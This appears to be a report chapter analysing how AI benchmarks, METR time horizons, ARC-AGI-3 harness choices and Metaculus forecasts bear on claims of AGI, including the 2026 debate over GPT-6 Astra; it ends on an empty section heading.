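WorldLeague, BEHAVIOR and RoboDojo measure some breadth and some depth. WorldLeague varies the kind of problem, BEHAVIOR has the longest list of chores, and RoboDojo uses three real robots. Their success rates measure part of depth, but provide little information about wear, safety or performance over a full day. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, robot benchmarks in general concentrate more on new conditions than on repeatability, speed or safety.

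None of the three scores plasticity or continuity. WorldLeague's memory tasks only require the robot to remember something from earlier in the same episode, so they don't test continuity. Larchenko and colleagues came closer to measuring plasticity when they moved Astra from a layout it had practised on to a new one. In the last two days of their work, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts. In the competition, every episode began with a fresh copy of Astra's frozen notes, so nothing it learned in one episode could help in the next. The competition was therefore a fair test of fixed skills, but it couldn't test continuity.

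*Physical AI* argues that assessing the four dimensions together requires following a system over time while holding its computing, practice, human help and safety limits constant. An examiner could leave a robot in a home for a month, give it new chores each week, record every failure and request for help, and then repeat the first week's chores. The examiner would need to do this in many homes to tell whether the robot performs well generally or is just suited to one house. By contrast, WorldLeague's examiners could test Fable on a task in 51 minutes.

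## How does the choice of benchmarks distort estimates of progress?

Leaving robots in many homes for a month would be informative, but slow and expensive, so test designers usually prefer tasks that a computer can run and mark in minutes. Developers can also train AI more easily on such tasks, so benchmarks full of them tend to make AI look more capable than it is at work in general. Some designers instead collect questions because AI models get them wrong, which makes AI look less capable.

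Critics had raised the general problem before chatbots became popular. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji and colleagues, compared broad benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. The paper argued that no fixed set of tasks can represent general ability, although researchers treated popular benchmarks, such as the photo collection ImageNet, as if they could. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), by Dehghani and colleagues, showed that changing a benchmark's tasks could change which method ranked first. The same objections apply to any task list for AGI, even though today's systems are far stronger than those of 2021. The later review by Bean and colleagues found that benchmarks still rarely used complete real-world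 tasks.

### How benchmarks compare with the labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measured how far benchmarks for AI agents differ from American jobs. Agents are systems that work in steps, for example by opening web pages or running programs, rather than answering once. The researchers gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of the tasks. GPT-5 then matched each sampled task to two lists from the O*NET job database, one of fields of work, such as business and finance, and one of activities, such as getting information. In a check of 90 tasks, human reviewers and GPT-5 agreed about 90% of the time.

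Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of American jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. At least 70% of the work in each of those three fields is digital, so the difficulty of testing physical work can't explain why benchmarks include so few examples from them. The benchmarks also concentrated on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

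This imbalance can exaggerate both ability and progress. Suppose a system completes 80% of programming tasks and 20% of everything else. On a benchmark in which 60% of the tasks are programming, it scores 56%. On a benchmark in which 7.6% of the tasks are programming, matching computing's share of real jobs, it scores 25%. If a new version completes 90% of the programming tasks but is no better at anything else, it gains 6 points on the first benchmark and less than 1 point on the second.

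Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", because programming tasks are easy to specify and check. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also acknowledge that programming may matter more than its share of jobs suggests, since software can do work in many other fields. They included only multi-step benchmarks, and single-step tests cover some of the neglected fields better.

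Only two of the 43 benchmarks were in Wang and colleagues' physical category: BEHAVIOR, which covers household chores, and FieldWorkArena, which covers field work. Many robot benchmarks test movements such as grasping or pushing, which are too basic to match to an occupation. Others show the goal in a picture instead of describing it, or use formulaic instructions such as "pick up trash". Wang and colleagues therefore advise caution about their findings on physical fields.

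The same caution applies to their finding that the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the activities list. Many O*NET activities can be digital or physical. "Getting information" could mean searching a database or climbing onto a roof to inspect it, and a database task is enough to count that activity as covered.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

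The researchers gave each new question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then wrote close variants of each question and kept a variant only if at least one model in a slightly larger group failed it. They also had four people try each original question without tools, and kept it only if at least three solved it. After further checks, they had 136 groups of four similar questions.

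Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better than that because each tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly and answer the rest reliably.

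Choosing questions that models have failed makes the models' scores lower than they would be on easy questions in general. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 easy questions, finds that no model fails 950 of them, and keeps the other 50. If a new model answers all 950 correctly and 97% of the 50, its accuracy is 99.85% on the full set but 97% on the benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the models weren't used to select them. The selection still lowers the newer models' scores to the extent that they share the older ones' weaknesses.

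The same kind of selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It misses about ten on its first try, and the designer builds a benchmark from those. If the same model tries them again, it will get about nine right, so its score will rise from zero to about 90% even though the model hasn't improved. Kelly and colleagues avoid this mistake by reporting fresh attempts, but anyone who compared those results with the original failures would overestimate how much models had improved.

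The human comparison has a similar problem. People answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, but only 80.3% before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard. The selection lowered the models' scores and raised the human score, yet the best models still did better than people on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 86%. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, although people's errors probably cluster too.

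An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. This share may not hold for AI mistakes in general, because the questions were chosen to be easy for people, and people were most accurate on visual questions. About 58% of the questions include a picture. People and models also tended to struggle with different kinds of question. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between their accuracies was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

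More reasoning did little to improve the models' vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. A robot's controller also has to judge positions and count objects, so this weakness could affect physical tasks. However, a robot can move its camera for a better view, which a model given a still picture can't do.

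### METR's time horizons

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. METR instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

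METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has each model try the tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and log is the natural logarithm. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that value, a model has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon.

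The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. With β at 0.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which matches the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

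Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, whereas METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They treat this as a question of construct validity, because a time horizon is a useful measure of ability only if human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI.

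The choice of tasks matters within software too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's test had only a few tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and many of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's measured time horizon by training it for those contests. This is a weakness in the test, but it isn't evidence that any developer exploited it.

### How horizons differ between fields

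METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other fields. In early 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

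A difference in growth rate can matter more than a difference in level. Suppose one field's horizon is 50 times shorter than another's, but both double every four months. The weaker field is less than two years behind, because a 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings. If the weaker field doubles only every 20 months, it needs more than nine years to reach the stronger field's current level.

The computer-use gap may have come partly from poor mouse control. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Robots with clumsy hands have a similar problem. These figures describe models from early 2025, and newer ones may control a mouse much better.

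METR measured driving differently, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. The data came mainly from Tesla drivers who track their own trips and may use the system only where they expect it to work well. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month doubling time is therefore evidence about Tesla's system, not about physical AI in general.

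For robots, METR collected scores on 18 simulated tasks from the benchmark RLBench and used the length of recorded demonstrations as the human time. Its written results give no horizon or growth rate for robots. METR also said that how task length relates to difficulty on RLBench still needed testing. A horizon means little if longer tasks aren't harder. For example, METR found that models had hardly more difficulty answering questions about longer videos, so it left video out of its main comparison. Robot tasks could have a similar problem, since carrying a box across a warehouse takes longer than plugging in a charger but may be easier.

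METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that its choice of fields could be biased. Researchers may build benchmarks for fields where they expect rapid progress, which would make progress look faster than it is across all work. Benchmark tasks are also usually cheap to run and score, so developers can train on similar tasks more easily than on most real work.

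### The latest horizons

By 2026, METR no longer had enough long software tasks to measure new models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

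METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which gives growth of about 3.6 times a year.

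The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how METR's analysis handled uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

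Models did much worse on some desk tasks that require judgement, so their weak results are not limited to physical tasks or clumsy mouse control. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Benchmarks can also overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' general benchmark scores. The estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the METR chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research. A more limited conclusion is that the two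 sets of tasks differ, since METR's have clear instructions and automatic marking, while company work is often messy. Even so, a forecaster who treats METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

### Do benchmarks steer research?

Benchmark choices could also affect progress itself if researchers work on whatever the benchmarks measure. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks "a primary driver" of agent development, but they measured only what benchmarks contain. Programming dominates those benchmarks, and models have become very good at it, but this correlation doesn't show that the benchmarks caused the improvement. Programming is easy to test and train on because computers can check code automatically. Developers can have a model try many solutions and reinforce the ones that work. Developers might have concentrated on code even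 without published benchmarks, especially since they use it in their own work.

Better evidence comes from testing models on new problems that imitate a benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, did this for GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce GSM8K's own questions tended to show larger drops. This suggests that GSM8K had affected what some models learned, perhaps by accident, since its questions were available online. It doesn't show that GSM8K changed which problems researchers chose to study.

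ImageNet is a clearer case of a benchmark changing research. In 2012 a neural network won its yearly contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks. The contest gave them a persuasive reason, although they might have switched later anyway as computing became cheaper. This is only one case, and researchers changed their methods more than the tasks they worked on.

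Researchers could test the effect more directly by comparing progress over time on similar tasks, some with a well-known benchmark and some without. *Humanity's First Exam* allows a small version of this test, because Kelly and colleagues published 112 questions and kept 432 secret. If later models improve only on the published questions, their developers probably trained them on those questions. If they improve on both sets but not on other visual tasks, the exam may have led developers to focus on the skills it tests.

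### Do correlated scores solve the problem?

A defender of benchmarks can argue that the choice of tasks hardly matters, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across dozens of language models. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on a similar pattern to combine many benchmarks into one measure.

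*Humanity's First Exam* also supports this defence. When its 18 models are ranked on mathematical and algorithmic questions, and again on visual ones, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.90 on the stricter measure, so the mathematical scores predict the visual ranking quite well.

The visual scores themselves would be harder to predict. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 93% on the mathematical questions and 48% on the visual ones. METR's results also show a gap between software and computer use. Both horizons grew at similar rates, but one stayed at least 40 times longer than the other. This matters for AGI because a criterion usually requires a certain level of ability in each area, and a high rank among today's models doesn't guarantee that level.

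Correlations also tend to be weaker among similar models. Among the nine best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between the two rankings drops from 0.90 to about 0.71. Much of the higher figure comes from comparing small, fast models with the most capable ones, which do better at almost everything.

There is much less evidence about whether the pattern extends to physical tasks. Three models have been tested on both *Humanity's First Exam* and WorldLeague, the benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and their ranking on one is the reverse of their ranking on the other.

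| Model | *Humanity's First Exam*, stricter measure | WorldLeague, mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 20.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.1% | 22.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 28.58 |

Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six. These results therefore don't show that models that are better at desk tasks are worse at physical ones, but they give no reason to assume that a lead in desk tasks carries over to physical tasks.

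Broader comparisons support the defence more strongly. The same three models took the top three places in WorldLeague, and Astra outscored a specialised robot model on chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. General ability therefore seems to help with at least some simulated physical tasks.

The comparison is harder to make on real robots. RoboDojo tested only specialised models, and a model such as π0.5 has no desk scores to compare because it can't write a legal brief or sit a mathematics exam. A proper test would have a dozen or more general-purpose models control the same real robot on the same tasks, and compare their ranking with their desk scores. It would need several models of similar ability, because a wide mix of weak and strong models could produce a high correlation even if desk scores did little to predict robot performance among the strongest.

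## Can one system pass some AGI tests and fail others?

A model can look like AGI on one test and fall well short on another. The best-documented example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Prominent people called it AGI within days, and the AGI Society then compared it with the tests researchers had proposed.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, he thought people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it "might be about this model". On September 6, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

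Nobody had to verify the claim, either. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Fixed dates had replaced the clause in the agreement that AGI would have triggered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

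### Four desk tests

OpenAI published dozens of scores with the model. These four show how widely they varied. Scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, are included for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer through its screen | 72.6% | 65.7% |
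| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% |

Astra averages 67.7% on the four tests, and its lowest score is 41.4%. It passes three of them if the pass mark is 50%, but only the mathematics test if the mark is 75%. All four consist of desk tasks, so physical tasks don't explain the differences between its scores.

The percentages don't all measure the same thing, though. The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks and covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection, so Astra may have completed fewer than 72.6% of those tasks. OpenAI's tables also give no human scores for these tests. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and an office worker might score above or below Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench. The scores therefore show that Astra's performance is uneven, but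 not which tests it would fail against a human baseline.

OpenAI's own tables show that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while three Claude models from Anthropic scored higher (65.7, 63.1 and 62.1). Someone who defined AGI as a high score on that index would have had to call a Claude model AGI before Astra.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

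The score that attracted the most attention was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that ARC Prize designed to measure efficient learning. Players get no instructions, so they have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. They score better if they use fewer actions, because each action gives them experience and a fast learner needs less of it.

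ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because this excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is harder to beat than a typical tester's performance. At its maximum reasoning setting, with a harness suited to OpenAI's models, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

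With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's best score was only 62.7%. A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra had written, so the rest of its reasoning was lost between requests. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations to fit in the model's input.

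| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When both settings are "high", the gap is 45 points rather than 37. Constantin points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On games it solved both ways, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with the adapter. This fits the explanation that without the adapter it kept having to work things out again. But the adapter both keeps the reasoning and compresses the conversation, and we can't tell from these results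 how much each change contributes.

Either score can be defended. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter gives Astra an ability the human testers also had. ARC Prize still wants the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the organization believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The disagreement is about what counts as the "system", not about the task list, the human baseline or the aggregation rule, and an examiner has to settle that question before any of those choices can produce a verdict.

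Either score is a large improvement, but some comparisons exaggerated it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol had used the standard harness. Constantin notes that her own publication, The Next Web, did the same. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had announced before Astra's release that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Astra matched people at learning this kind of game, but ARC Prize's tasks don't test whether it could learn a trade as efficiently.

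### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society published its comparison on September 10. It started with seven proposals reviewed in a 2020 survey, including the imitation game, the coffee test and the employment test. Two less well-known proposals were the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which it must solve problems with whatever objects are in a room. The Society added newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, broader frameworks such as DeepMind's levels, and research on game playing, robots, automated laboratories and self-driving cars.

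Six of these proposals involve at least some physical work: the coffee test, the employment test, the robot student test, and the research on robots, laboratories and driving. OpenAI's launch results include no robot tests, so they provide no direct evidence about the physical part of these proposals. Other researchers later tested Astra on simulated robots, with mixed results.

Astra also has no results of its own on some non-physical tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models instead. This rests on the reasonable inference that a newer model converses at least as well as an older one. Astra might pass several of the tests it hasn't taken, so its missing results are not failures.

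The Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Both achievements count if the candidate for AGI is "OpenAI's AI", but only the second counts if it is Astra.

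### Ten tasks from a bet

One test in the comparison comes from a 2024 bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

Three of the tasks involve understanding or learning something new: following the plot of an unfamiliar film, doing the same with a novel, and mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Four are professional tasks: writing short biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The last three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific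 discoveries.

None of the ten tasks requires a body, so a system with no physical ability could pass all ten. But Marcus had earlier proposed a physical test, in which a robot cooks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark strengthens this objection, because a system that did all seven of the other tasks would still need one of the three prize-level ones to reach eight. Hardly any humans could pass, since very few have written a prizewinning book or made a Nobel-level discovery, and those few would also need to program and write legal briefs. The bet is a useful test of AI progress, but using it as a criterion for AGI means comparing a system with humanity's best specialists.

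Astra's results are relevant to only some of the tasks in the bet. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, although commercial video games are much more varied. Its Navier–Stokes work shows that it could formalise at least one difficult proof, but the bet requires a system to formalise arbitrary ones.

### Why experts disagree about Astra

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the Astra announcement came years late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, because language lets a system attempt so many other tasks. Some people who lose their language after brain damage can still play chess or compose music, but he sees no such separation between language and other abilities in language models. He requires a very broad range of tasks but almost no minimum level of performance on any of them. By that standard, Astra's scores matter little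 because much weaker models had already qualified.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. An eight-year-old is a low baseline, so Walsh's doubt depends on how results from different tasks are combined. He applies a minimum rule, under which failing one easy task is enough to disqualify a system. Astra's speed with spreadsheets and forms, which Brockman praised, would count for more under an average.

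*Humanity's First Exam* later gave Walsh's prediction some support. Most adults found the questions easy, but over repeated tries Astra made at least one mistake in about a sixth of the groups of similar questions. Nobody has given the exam to eight-year-olds, though. People also make careless mistakes, so a fair minimum rule would have to allow for some human error.

Ben Goertzel, who helped choose the name AGI, uses Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Most criteria require a system to match a capable person, so this would be an odd reason to deny that it has reached human level. His more serious objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark. That makes creativity one of the required tasks, and someone would still have to decide how to test for it. The Lovelace Test is one attempt to do so.

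Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But he also said that reports suggested the model was a genuine advance, in a "hot take" that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread. He was especially pleased that it built symbolic models of the world, an approach he had promoted for years. ARC Prize had seen Astra invent a shorthand for the games, in which an entry such as "extend8 to3" recorded a planned move.

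Marcus still questions which tasks the evidence covers. After OpenAI released further mathematical results from an unreleased model in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI, or it could be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't published the failure rate or explained the method. Even correct proofs don't show whether the same ability extends to work that no computer can check.

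OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans (the human baseline), at what (the task list), and with which tools (the harness). She concludes that Astra hasn't been shown to be AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By the same reasoning, no one could show that it isn't AGI.

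OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but the company didn't use that definition to test the claim. As EconoTimes (2026) noted, OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Among the published scores, those from Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench come closest to testing the charter's definition. But without human results for comparison, they can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, even if the charter's "work" means only desk work.

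### What later models changed

By late November, ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguished Astra from its main competitors. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It also lists 99.95% for the original GPT-6, which is close to the score GPT-6 got with an adapter, so the newer models probably also used harnesses that suited them. Anyone who considered Astra AGI because of this test would now have to consider models from three companies AGI.

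The list also includes models that do well on one version of the test and fail the next. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the first and 5.81% on the second. If harnesses account for part of this gap, a better harness might raise the ARC-AGI-3 scores considerably, as it did for Astra.

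Progress on professional work was slower. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Adding those points to the predecessor's launch score gives about 64.5%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model did no better than the old one on a combined measure of coding ability.

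Artificial Analysis also tried the new models on an early version of a robotics test for language models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the company is adding harder tasks because the leading models can already do most of the basic ones. In WorldLeague, however, Fable 5.2 achieved only 13 of 60 goals. Someone who counted physical ability toward AGI would still have to choose between a robotics test on which Fable does well and one on which it mostly fails.

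## How far do forecasts move when robots are part of the definition?

Adding a physical task to a definition of AGI can delay its arrival or leave the date unchanged, but can't bring it forward, because any system that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Forecasters have given dates for AGI under many definitions, and their medians, the years by which they see a 50% chance, range from 2028 to 2116. Whether a definition includes robots explains little of that spread.

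### Two questions on Metaculus

The best-known comparison comes from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts into a community median. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions that a system could meet without a body. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder ones, including a task for a robot. Both questions require a single system to meet all four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the harder version.

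| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
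| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first try |
| Game or robot | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

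The robot condition is easier to meet than it looks, because one successful demonstration is enough, even from a robot that usually fails. But building the car requires many precise connections, which current robots are bad at making.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general" median | "General" median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| February–March 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 3.5 years |
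| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6.2 years |
| March 2026 | About April 2028 | September 2032 | 4.4 years |

The last readings came before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so forecasters may have moved both dates since then.

The two questions differ in all their other conditions too, so the gap between their medians can't be read as the extra time that forecasters expect robots to need. The general question has a longer and more hostile Turing test, a broad exam and a programming test, so it would probably have a later median even without the model car. The weak question has two conditions about learning from limited experience that the general question lacks.

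### How a date can slip while models improve

Between March 2025 and March 2026, the weak question's median moved about 18 months later, although models improved rapidly over that year. Part of the shift happened simply because time passed without a qualifying system. In March 2025, the community gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify before September 2025, and none did. A forecaster who learned nothing else would rule out those dates and move the median to the date that previously had 62.5% of the probability before it (the 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date was between October 2026, the old median, and May 2029, the old 75% mark. The actual median in October 2025 was August 2027, which is in that range.

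In October 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of success before March 12, 2026, and that date also passed with the question still open. So the later medians don't show that forecasters had become less impressed with AI.

The conditions can also cause delays. Someone has to run all the tests on one system and announce the results, and AI companies have little reason to test a 2026 model on a 1984 Atari game. The SAT condition may get harder to meet as models improve, because developers train them on more and more text from the internet. That text contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a model could get every question right and still not qualify.

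The passage of time explains little of the general question's slip in 2025. In February of that year, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of success before October 2026, so little of the probability had expired by October 2025. Yet the median date slipped by three and a half years over those months. Existing forecasters must have changed their minds, or the roughly 300 people who joined were more sceptical.

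### The same question without the robot

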